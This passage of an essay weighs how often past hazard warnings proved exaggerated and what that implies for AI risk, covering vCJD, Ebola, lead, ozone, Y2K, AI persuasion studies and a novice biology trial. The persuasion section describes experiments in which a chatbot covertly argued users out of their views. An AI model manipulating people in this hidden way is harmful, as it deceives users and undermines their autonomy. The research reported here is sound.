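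Other researchers got much closer at about the same time. Valleron, Boelle and colleagues (2001), in *Estimation of epidemic size and incubation time based on age characteristics*, forecast 205 British cases in total, with an upper limit of 403. They assumed that a person's risk fell steeply with age after 15 and that all infections had happened in the 1980s. d'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith (2001), in *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic*, thought millions of people might be infected, but that in that case most would die of something else before developing the disease, leaving at most several thousand cases. The evidence of the time could therefore support a much lower ceiling than 136,000, but only with stronger assumptions. Valleron's assumptions produced a good forecast, but that doesn't prove that a cautious scientist should have relied on them in 2001.

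Later forecasts were not always more accurate, since the very wide forecast of 2000 was right and a narrower one from 2010 will probably prove wrong. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) allowed for infection through blood transfusions and for people whose genes might delay the disease by decades. Roberts and colleagues report that its forecast had a median of 390 further cases and a 95% interval of 84 to 3,000. Only a handful have occurred since. Even if 65 more occurred, as in the pessimistic scenario that Roberts and colleagues tested, the total since the forecast would be below 84.

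Some doubt remains, because surveys of stored appendixes found abnormal prion protein, the presumed cause of the disease, in about one in 2,000 to 4,000. In a country of 60 million, that would be 15,000 to 30,000 people. But the surveys also found the protein in samples from before the BSE epidemic and in people born after the strictest food controls, so people who have it may not have been infected by beef. Kuru, a related disease in Papua New Guinea, has taken more than 40 years after infection to appear in some people.

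Ghani's model already allowed for the food controls, so they can't explain most of the gap between the high forecasts and the actual toll. The likelier reason is that BSE does not pass easily from cattle to people, which nobody could have tested directly.

### Ebola in 2014

The projection of Ebola cases in West Africa is harder to judge, because it described what would happen if nobody did anything more. By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 cases. To help plan the response, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the CDC in the United States built a spreadsheet model, which they described in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They estimated that, without further measures or changes in behaviour such as safer burials, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015. They thought officials were missing many patients,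 so they also multiplied this figure by 2.5, which gave 1.4 million.

The multiplier came from comparing the number of hospital beds the model predicted Ebola patients would fill on 28 August with the number experts estimated they were filling. The ratio was about 2.5. Meltzer and colleagues warned that the true ratio could vary between regions and change over time.

The rest of the projection came from steady doubling. Cases in the two countries together were doubling about every 20 days, so they would double about seven times in the 142 days between the end of August and 20 January, rising from 2,914 to roughly 400,000. The model's figure is higher partly because the epidemic was growing faster in Liberia. With a doubling time of 25 days, the same calculation would give about 150,000. Because a small error in the growth rate can change a five-month projection this much, Meltzer and colleagues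 suggested that it might be better to project no more than about three months ahead.

They also modelled what would happen if people acted. If 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated elsewhere by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. In another scenario, each 30-day delay in expanding treatment roughly tripled the peak number of new cases a day. The report said the higher projections would become "very unlikely" once the promised measures were in place.

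By 20 January the World Health Organization had counted about 19,000 cases in the two countries. That count should be compared with the projection of 550,000, which also leaves out unreported cases and was 29 times as high. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, eventually reached about 28,600 reported cases and killed about 11,300 people.

CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the earlier figures had shown what could happen "if nothing were done", and listed what people had done since, including building treatment units, handing out home care kits and teaching communities about the disease. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't show that 550,000 people would otherwise have fallen ill. There were already signs that the model's growth rate was too high. It forecast about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September, when the two countries had reported about 6,000, though some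 reports were late. Many of the treatment units that Americans built in Liberia opened after cases had begun to fall and treated few patients. Part of the improvement probably came from frightened people changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, which the projection had expressly left out.

Conditions like these are easily lost in a headline. *CJD from sheep could kill thousands*, a farming news story from FWi, gave a figure of up to 150,000 deaths, which applied only if BSE had got into British sheep. The lead scientist said his team had not tried to estimate how likely that was.

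### Lead, a danger that early estimates understated

Forecasts can also underestimate a hazard. In the 1960s American health officials worried about lead in a child's blood only when it reached 60 micrograms per decilitre. They lowered this level to 30 in 1975 and to 10 in 1991, as researchers found harm in children who had seemed well.

The change greatly increased the apparent size of the problem. In the late 1970s, when American drivers still used a great deal of leaded petrol, about 4% of young children had at least 30 micrograms, the level set in 1975, and nearly nine in ten had at least 10, the level set in 1991. Moving from the 1975 level to the 1991 level therefore raised the number of these same children counted as having too much lead about 22-fold.

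The total harm did not rise by as much, because children with less lead generally lose less IQ, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined data on more than 1,300 children from several countries and found that IQ fell by about four points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms, but only by about two more between 10 and 20. The first few micrograms seem to do the most damage, so the old limits missed much of it. Children also took in lead from sources other than petrol, including old paint and the solder in food cans.

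The warnings about lead were too low and the forecasts for vCJD were too high, but these two cases don't show how often either error occurs. The lead case does show that a record comparing predicted with actual harm should allow for underestimates as well as overestimates.

### Ozone and the world that didn't happen

When people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm. The damage to the ozone layer is the clearest example, because scientists can calculate much of what would have happened if no one had acted.

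In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979, and another put it at 2% to 4% in 1984. A reader of the second report could reasonably have thought that the first warnings were inflated. A year later, Joe Farman and his colleagues reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% each spring. None of the standard models had predicted this, because they left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles.

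Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later banned nearly all of them. The ozone layer is now only a few per cent thinner than in 1980 over most of the world, and scientists expect the Antarctic hole to close in about 40 years. In 2009 Paul Newman, a NASA scientist, and his colleagues modelled a world without the treaty, in which production of the gases kept growing by 3% a year. In the model, 17% of the ozone was gone by 2020 and about two thirds by 2065. By then, the power of summer sunlight to burn skin had more than doubled in the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere.

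The comparison depends on the model and the assumption about growth. The chemistry is well tested, since models of this kind can reproduce measured ozone losses. The assumed 3% growth is more doubtful. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before any treaty, and other countries might have cut back once more people got sunburned. But slower growth would mostly have postponed the damage, because the gases stay in the air for decades. A reviewer can therefore be confident that the treaty prevented serious harm, but less confident that it prevented the loss of two thirds of the ozone.

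### The year 2000 problem

No such model exists for the millennium bug, one of the two candidates for a needless precaution that *Late lessons* was left with in 2001. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in January 2000 they might treat the year as 1900. Some people predicted power cuts, bank failures and worse. Estimates of what governments and companies worldwide spent on repairs range from about $300 billion to $600 billion.

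Very little went wrong on the day, but some failures were serious for the people affected. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the United States lost the use of some spy satellites for a few days. These failures show that the defect was real, but not how much damage it would have done if nobody had repaired the other programs.

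Sceptics of the Y2K repair effort point to countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain but had hardly more trouble. This is better evidence than how little went wrong on the night, because it compares places that prepared with places that prepared less. But the comparison is imperfect, because some of these countries relied less on old computer systems, and all of them could install software that suppliers had already corrected at other customers' expense. Organizations that did nothing could also repair faults after they appeared, often cheaply.

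Still, if the bug could have blacked out whole countries, it should have done so somewhere, so the warnings of general collapse were probably inflated. More modest warnings, about wrong bills and failed payrolls, were probably sound, but nobody knows how much of the spending was needed to prevent such faults.

### How to score a harm that did not come

Let F be the harm that somebody forecast if nothing was done, H the harm that would really have happened in that case, and e the share of it that people prevented. The harm that a reviewer can observe afterwards is

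observed harm = H(1 − e)

The forecast was too high if F was greater than H. But the reviewer can't observe H, and a low observed harm may mean either that H was small or that e was large. In the Ebola case, the 19,000 reported cases were about 3.5% of the 550,000 forecast. The forecast could have been exactly right, with people preventing 96.5% of the cases, or ten times too high, with people preventing about 65% of 55,000 cases.

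The reviewer therefore needs independent evidence about H. It may come from a tested model, as with ozone, or from places that took fewer precautions, as with the year 2000 problem. Early results, such as the Ebola count for September, can also help if they came in before the measures could have had much effect. Where there is no such evidence, the reviewer should record the case as undecided. Counting it as a false alarm would penalize people for warnings that worked, but counting it as a success would let anyone excuse a bad forecast by pointing to the precautions that followed.

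Forecasts that give a range need a different test. Across many 95% ranges, about one outcome in 20 should fall outside, and a much larger share falling below the range would suggest that the forecasts were inflated. Similarly, a disaster given a 1% chance will usually not happen, so only a long series of such warnings can show whether 1% was too high. Even then, the test measures only accuracy, and a wrong forecast may have been reasonable at the time, like the 1976 swine flu forecast.

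None of the reviews of past warnings recorded enough to calculate a rate of exaggeration. On a list that marks hazards only as real or not real, vCJD and lead get the same mark, although the highest forecasts for vCJD were far above the toll and the early limits for lead missed most of the children at risk. If all ten hazards on such a list were real, the forecasts of their size could have been about right or ten times too high, and the list would be identical. A high share of false alarms would not establish the rate either, because some of those warnings may have been reasonable at the time. To calculate it, a reviewer would need the size forecast in each warning, the conditions attached to the forecast, the evidence then available and an estimate of the harm that would have followed without any action.

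## How the record of past scares is used in argument about AI

None of these reviews can show how often warnings are exaggerated, but people still use the same history to argue about AI. Sceptics list predicted disasters that never came and infer that an AI disaster won't come either. Their opponents list warnings that proved right, or reply that harmless early models are weak evidence about more powerful later ones.

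### A series of panics

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the sceptical argument most bluntly in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He describes fear of AI as the latest of many panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". He cites a magazine that announced an age of famine in 1964, though an age of obesity followed. He also cites writers in the early 1970s who thought the earth could not support 4 billion people; it now has 8 billion. His other examples are peak oil and two centuries of fear that machines will destroy jobs. His one exception is nuclear war, a real threat that he thinks became the template for imaginary ones. He attributes the current alarm partly to companies and commentators who have learned that frightening stories attract an audience, and he worries that it will lead to laws that hold back economies.

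Some of these predictions plainly failed. But famine, overpopulation and peak oil are not three independent failures, because they are all forms of the idea that growing demand will exhaust what the earth can supply. Green and Armstrong's list of 26 alarms also counted related alarms separately.

Another of Lewis's examples of a false alarm is weak. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths, and Lewis counts this as wrong because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. That figure covers only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated about 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit warned of a deadly pandemic just before one began, and may have been within a factor of two on the toll.

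The disagreement over jobs is about what the warning was. The pseudonymous blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right* (2025), points out that machines did put textile workers out of work. Lewis and the workers who broke the machines can both be right, because Lewis is talking about the total number of jobs, which grew, while the workers were worried about their own trade.

algon33 says the same of several other fears that people now laugh at. Coffee houses did breed revolution, books did weaken the habit of memorizing long poems, and television and the internet did destroy people's ability to read complex works. By the standards of those who gave the warnings, the essay argues, the harm arrived. This is a useful correction to the sceptics' lists, because a warning combines a prediction with a judgement about what is bad. A king who expected coffee houses to produce rebels predicted correctly,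 even if the rebels were delighted.

However, algon33 chose both the examples and the verdicts, and some of the verdicts are doubtful. It would be hard to show that television destroyed anyone's ability to read a difficult book. The correction also matters less for warnings of an AI catastrophe than for warnings about jobs or habits. Almost everyone would regard millions of deaths as harm, so the dispute is about whether the prediction is true.

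A list of warnings that came true is as selective as a list of warnings that failed, so neither should change anyone's view much. Mazur's 31 cases are the closest to a list chosen without regard to how the warnings turned out, and he judged more of them true than false.

### The life cycle of an apocalypse

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about the history of industry, makes a more careful argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He looks only at popular fears that technology will destroy civilization and finds none before the First World War. In the 1860s some British intellectuals worried that the coal would run out, but the public took little notice. If he is right, the common claim that people once expected trains and electricity to end the world is false. Victorian doctors did have a much smaller fear, suspecting that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers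 mad.

After 1918, many people came to expect ruin. Stanley Baldwin, the former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. Later generations feared nuclear explosions, then worldwide fallout, then a "nuclear winter" caused by smoke. Others feared overpopulation, exhausted mines, pollution and global warming.

Landau-Taylor thinks these fears developed in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then publish a vivid scenario set a decade or two ahead, with looser assumptions but careful caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the scenario without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks the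 weak step is always the move from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

He does not conclude that AI is harmless. He says that each prediction should be evaluated on its technical merits, and he accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing. But he argues that such stories have a large audience. If a fear would spread almost as widely when it was unfounded as when it was sound, its popularity has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence either way. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on how many past fears proved unfounded. It applies to magazine covers and opinion polls, but not to experiments on what AI systems can do.

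The historical record that Landau-Taylor offers in support is harder to interpret. Only survivors can compile such a list, so it could never include a correct prediction of human extinction. Predictions of lesser disasters are a fairer test, and some of those on his list were partly right. Baldwin was wrong about civilization, but Landau-Taylor acknowledges that the people who foresaw the bombing of cities were right, and he estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population. In the terms used here, Baldwin's warning was inflated rather than false. The list also includes pollution, which wealthy countries reduced by making industry install filters and treat its waste. This averted at least part of the harm, and the warnings may have helped.

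The life cycle he describes also implies it is too early to count AI among the failures. Fear of AI reached the general public after ChatGPT was released in 2022, so a wait of 20 or 30 years would end in the 2040s or 2050s. *AI 2027*, the best-known recent scenario, does not provide an earlier test. Landau-Taylor notes that when it was published in 2025, its authors' median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2032.

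### Crying wolf about each new model

A more specific charge is that people who work on AI safety raise the alarm about every new model, and every model turns out to be harmless. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a version of this charge about the future. He fears that exaggerated claims about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will create a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" in which nobody listens when AGI does arrive. He could be right even if the danger is real.

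Whether the alarms were false depends on what the people who raised them had predicted. One supporter of AI safety work asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had proved wrong, and received none that qualified. The search was not thorough, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were on the supporter's side of the debate, but critics had good reason to reply with their best example.

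The replies did include proposals for rules that now look too strict. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed outside audits and tight security for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a pause for any whose developers could not show that they were trustworthy. Models above the lower limit were already in public use. If governments had adopted the proposal, reviewers like Hansen and Tickner might now list it as needless. But someone can propose a precaution without predicting disaster, because a precaution can be worthwhile even when the disaster is unlikely.

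The lack of falsified predictions is also less impressive than it sounds. Landau-Taylor observes that careful writers describe possible scenarios, so they "are never publicly proven wrong". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of those who expect AI to kill everyone, declines to give dates. A warning with no date or probability deserves no credit for not having been proven wrong, because it can't be. The person who made the appeal at least set a deadline, conceding that the charge of crying wolf would be fair if no AI able to overpower humanity had appeared within about ten years.

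### The rising dose

The blogger Scott Alexander answers the charge in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with the example of an experimental drug. A doctor advises a patient not to take 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and feels fine. The doctor then advises against a higher dose, but the patient takes 250 mg and later 500 mg without trouble, and decides the doctor is a fraud. The patient then takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that each dose might be dangerous, so the three safe doses did not prove the doctor wrong.

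Alexander thinks the same mistake is common in arguments about AI. When California was considering a bill requiring safety tests for the largest models, some opponents objected that safety advocates had already worried about models trained with 10²³ and then 10²⁴ operations, and that both had turned out to be safe. Alexander compares these models to the 100 mg and 250 mg doses, whose safety did not show that a larger dose would be safe.

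He also uses Western arms deliveries to Ukraine to show that a few safe outcomes should barely change a modest estimate of risk. Under one theory, there is a 2% chance that Russia will respond to each new type of weapon with a nuclear strike. Under a rival theory, there is no chance. If the two theories start out equally likely, three deliveries without a strike give a likelihood ratio of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.94, which reduces the probability of the first theory from 50% to 48.5%.

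Suppose two theories start out equally likely. One says that each new AI model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other says that there is no chance. It would take 109 safe releases to bring the probability of the first theory down to 10%. If that theory had given a 50% chance each time, three safe releases would have brought it down to 11%. The confidence of the warnings therefore matters as much as their number. Someone who says that the next model will probably cause a catastrophe should lose credibility within a few releases, while someone who puts the chance at 2% should lose it very slowly.

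The drug example depends on the assumption that a danger point exists. This is reasonable for a drug, since even water is poisonous in a large enough dose. For AI, Alexander argues that it would be surprising if systems in the year 2500 still could not hack important computers or help terrorists. Few people would disagree, but a reader can be almost certain of this and still doubt that AI will ever be able to destroy humanity, which is a much stronger claim.

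When it is uncertain whether a danger point exists, safe outcomes should reduce belief that it does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one lies within the next ten steps, with each step equally likely to be the dangerous one.

| Safe steps so far | Chance that a danger point lies in the ten steps | Chance that the next step is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 41% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
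| 9 | 9% | 9% |

Each safe step makes it less likely that the range contains any danger, as the sceptics say. But the next step becomes riskier, as in Alexander's example, because the remaining probability is spread over fewer steps. After nine safe steps, a reader should think danger much less likely than at the start, but should be almost twice as worried about the tenth step as about the first.

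These results depend on the assumed range. If the danger point were equally likely to lie at any of 100 steps, nine safe steps would lower belief that it exists only from 50% to 48%. If it was most likely to lie in the first few steps, getting past them would also lower the estimated risk of the next step. People who warn about AI can therefore make their warnings testable by saying where they expect the danger and how likely it is at each stage.

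A step that caused no visible harm is also evidence of safety only if the harm would have appeared by now. A patient who feels well the day after taking a drug has learned nothing about liver damage that takes ten years to develop, and asbestos workers felt well for decades. A month without incident after a model's release is some evidence against quick misuse, but very little against harms that would build up as more people came to depend on the model.

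Alexander accepts that his argument does not cover every repeated warning. If someone warns before every election that one party will abolish democracy, there is no reason to think the chance must rise each time until it becomes a certainty. Repeated false alarms should then count against the person giving them, and how quickly depends on how confident the warnings were. His defence of repeated caution therefore works only for people who have an independent reason to expect the risk to grow.

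### GPT-2 and the flood of fake text

Few AI warnings are specific enough to check, but there is now evidence on three of them. A warning can be sound, inflated, unresolved or early. An early warning is right about the kind of harm but comes before anyone could do much of it with the systems available at the time.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing in fluent English. It withheld the full version for nine months because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode became a standard joke about a program "too dangerous to release", although the fears had been about fake text and fraud, not the end of the world.

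OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was probably exaggerated, since no widespread harm followed the full model's release, but it was early as a warning about programs of this type. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) says that OpenAI's first report on covert political campaigns using its models described five operations. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The misuse that OpenAI had foreseen did happen, but the company found little effect on real audiences.

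### Persuasion in the laboratory and outside it

In October 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He was less specific about the consequences than about the ability itself.

Researchers have confirmed AI's persuasive ability, at least in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something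 unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, had been paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the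 number of accurate claims.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Neither the human persuaders' effect nor the effect on donations was still detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so most of the change in opinion seems to wear off within a year.

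A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the feared use of AI. It divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

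The two studies agree that discussing a policy with an AI can change a person's views substantially. They differ on what happens when the person hasn't agreed to a debate. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have such a conversation. Joshua Kalla, one of those three researchers, had also worked on a study that gives more reason for concern. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in surveys of 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

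The gap between 1 point and 21 may exaggerate the difference between secret and open persuasion. The secret chatbot tried to persuade people only when the topic came up, and many people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so some may have received very little persuasion in eight weeks. A chatbot that raised the topic itself might have a larger effect, though users might also notice what it was doing. The effect of the open conversation would probably fade as well, and if it faded as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg's follow-up, only about 3 of the 21 points would remain. Since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, a shift of 1 point could matter in a close contest if one company or government controlled what the chatbots told them.

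So far there is little sign of such influence in elections. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and seeing an AI-generated advertisement differs from talking with a chatbot. A campaign that used chatbots to text voters provides better evidence. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by 12.9 points, as Hackenburg's participants did, the average shift among all targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points.

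Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that attention is the main obstacle. He cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is worthwhile for a campaign but not revolutionary.

Altman's forecast about AI's ability to persuade therefore came true within three years. Claims that AI persuasion is already deciding elections look exaggerated. We don't yet know whether it will lead to strange outcomes later. That depends heavily on whether people come to trust chatbots enough to ask them for advice on how to vote.

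### Help for novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies and governments also warn that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. Models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but a person who has read good instructions may still be unable to follow them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help with the laboratory work itself. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave 77 of them chatbots and internet access, and the other 76 internet access only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

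Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at keeping human cells alive, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. They also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

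The models came from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 families, plus OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last weeks of the trial. The developers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous questions, so refusals can't explain the weak result. Participants had only four hours of training with the chatbots, so poor use might explain it, though those who used the chatbots more did no better on the cell task.

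Before the results were known, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of people with chatbots and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. The chatbot figure was about five times too high. But the forecasters overestimated novices in general, and the trial can't rule out their view that chatbots would roughly double the success rate. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

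A warning that the chatbots of mid-2025 would let most novices do this work was exaggerated. It is still unknown whether they gave a smaller but dangerous amount of help. It is also unknown whether today's models do, and the trial is limited evidence about them because they are much more capable than the models it tested. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not test people who already had some training, whom a chatbot might help more. If success remained as rare as it was in 2025, a new trial would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as the 2025 trial had, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

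## Turning the past record into a prior for an AI warning

People who call an AI warning inflated may mean that the harm is absent, that it is real but smaller than stated, or that the proposed measure is not worth its cost. Reviews of past warnings mostly bear on the first claim, since none recorded enough to calculate a rate of exaggeration. Whether a measure is worth its cost depends on more than the record. Even if 42% of warnings are false, any measure that costs less than about 1.4 times the loss it would prevent (58/42) is worth taking under the cost rule for acting.

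### Two starting points and one update

The audit by Hansen and Tickner gives a false alarm share of 12.5% among settled cases (4 false, 28 real). Mazur's sample, taken from a list made before most outcomes were known, gives 42% (13 false, 18 valid), with a 95% interval of about 26% to 59%.

Suppose the person giving a new warning stands to gain funding from it. Nobody has measured how much this should count, so assume for illustration that 60% of false warnings and 40% of sound ones come from people with such a motive. The likelihood ratio is then 60/40, or 1.5, in favour of the warning being false. This raises the odds that the warning is false from 4:28 to 6:28 (a probability of 18%) if we start from the audit, and from 13:18 to 19.5:18 (52%) if we start from Mazur.

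| Starting point | False, before the update | False, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, settled cases | 12.5% | 18% |
| Audit, counting unregulated alarms as false | 35% | 45% |
| Mazur, low end of the interval | 26% | 35% |
| Mazur | 42% | 52% |
| Mazur, high end of the interval | 59% | 68% |
| Green and Armstrong, with seven verdicts reversed | 73% | 80% |

The funding motive adds between 5 and 10 percentage points in each row, while switching from the audit to Mazur adds 29. Mazur's starting odds are about five times the audit's. The funding motive multiplies the odds by 1.5, so it would take four independent pieces of evidence of that strength to make up the difference (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

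Green and Armstrong's result, 26 false alarms out of 26, can't serve as a prior. It gives odds of 26 to 0 that a warning is false, which is a probability of 100%, and no evidence can lower that.

Money can also motivate people to deny a danger. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if anyone linked their products to a hazard. If a company would issue the same denial whether or not the risk was real, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk. The same is true of an alarm from a campaign group that would raise it about any new product.

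### Why the finding on sources is not a likelihood ratio

Warnings from scientists in Mazur's sample proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizens' groups, but this does not justify doubling the odds for any warning that comes from a scientist. Mazur compared the share of true warnings in each group of sources. Updating the odds requires a likelihood ratio, which compares how often true warnings and false warnings come from scientists. Mazur's finding is compatible with quite different likelihood ratios, as two invented ways of dividing the 31 cases show.

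| | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from scientists | 11 true, 2 false | 15 true, 5 false |
| Warnings from others | 7 true, 11 false | 3 true, 8 false |
| Share true, scientists and others | 85% and 39% | 75% and 27% |
| Likelihood ratio of a scientific source | (11/18)/(2/13) = 4.0 | (15/18)/(5/13) = 2.2 |

Both divisions have 18 true and 13 false warnings, and in both the scientists are right more than twice as often. Yet a scientific source is nearly twice as strong evidence that a warning is true in division A as in the other. Using the finding therefore requires the count of true and false warnings for each kind of source.

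It is also unclear which AI warnings would qualify. The scientists who did well in Mazur's sample were reporting ordinary research. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is ordinary research too, but an interview with the head of an AI company and an open letter are not. This holds even if many scientists sign the letter, because signing is closer to what a citizens' group does than to publishing a result.

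### How AI warnings differ from the old ones

Most of the hazards on Mazur's list, such as DDT and the birth control pill, were already in use when people warned about them. Many AI warnings are about systems that nobody has built yet, so they can also turn out wrong because the feared capability never arrives. A reader who gives the capability an 80% chance of arriving, and thinks Mazur's 58% applies once it does, should give the warning a 46% chance of being true. The closest parallels in the audit are the forecasts of swine flu and corn blight, which were also about something that hadn't happened yet. Both were wrong, but we can't estimate a rate from two cases on a list of alleged false alarms.

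Researchers could also measure people's exposure to the older hazards. They counted asbestos workers' years on the job and followed their health, yet the disputes still lasted decades. Researchers have nothing comparable to measure for human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, explains that estimates of this risk rely on theory and expert judgement about events that have never happened, and that there is no standard way to calculate them. J. W. Anderson remarked in *Resources* that disputes over health and the environment usually take place at the outer frontier of research, where even disinterested observers can be misled. Disputes over the motives of future machines are even further from established research.

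The gap is much smaller for some AI warnings. For example, a claim that a popular chatbot is making its users lonelier concerns an existing product, and researchers can count and survey its users. Mazur's 42% is a reasonable starting point for such a claim.

Another difference is that some of the best-known AI warnings come from the manufacturers. Makers of asbestos and leaded petrol generally played down the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 10% to 25%. An admission that could hurt the speaker's own business is usually strong evidence. If manufacturers admitted a danger in 20% of cases where it was real and 1% of cases where it was not, an admission would have a likelihood ratio of 20. But an AI company may also benefit from the warning, because it implies that the company's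 product is very powerful, which appeals to investors. If the companies would say much the same without the danger, the ratio is close to 1.

Their conduct does not settle the matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that the same executives kept developing AI at full speed. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argued that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected powerful AI within one or two years but wanted to start with transparency laws, which would be far too slow on that timetable. Amodei may have only half believed the warning, or may have thought that stricter laws would do harm or could not pass. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei later called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, which fits the warning better.

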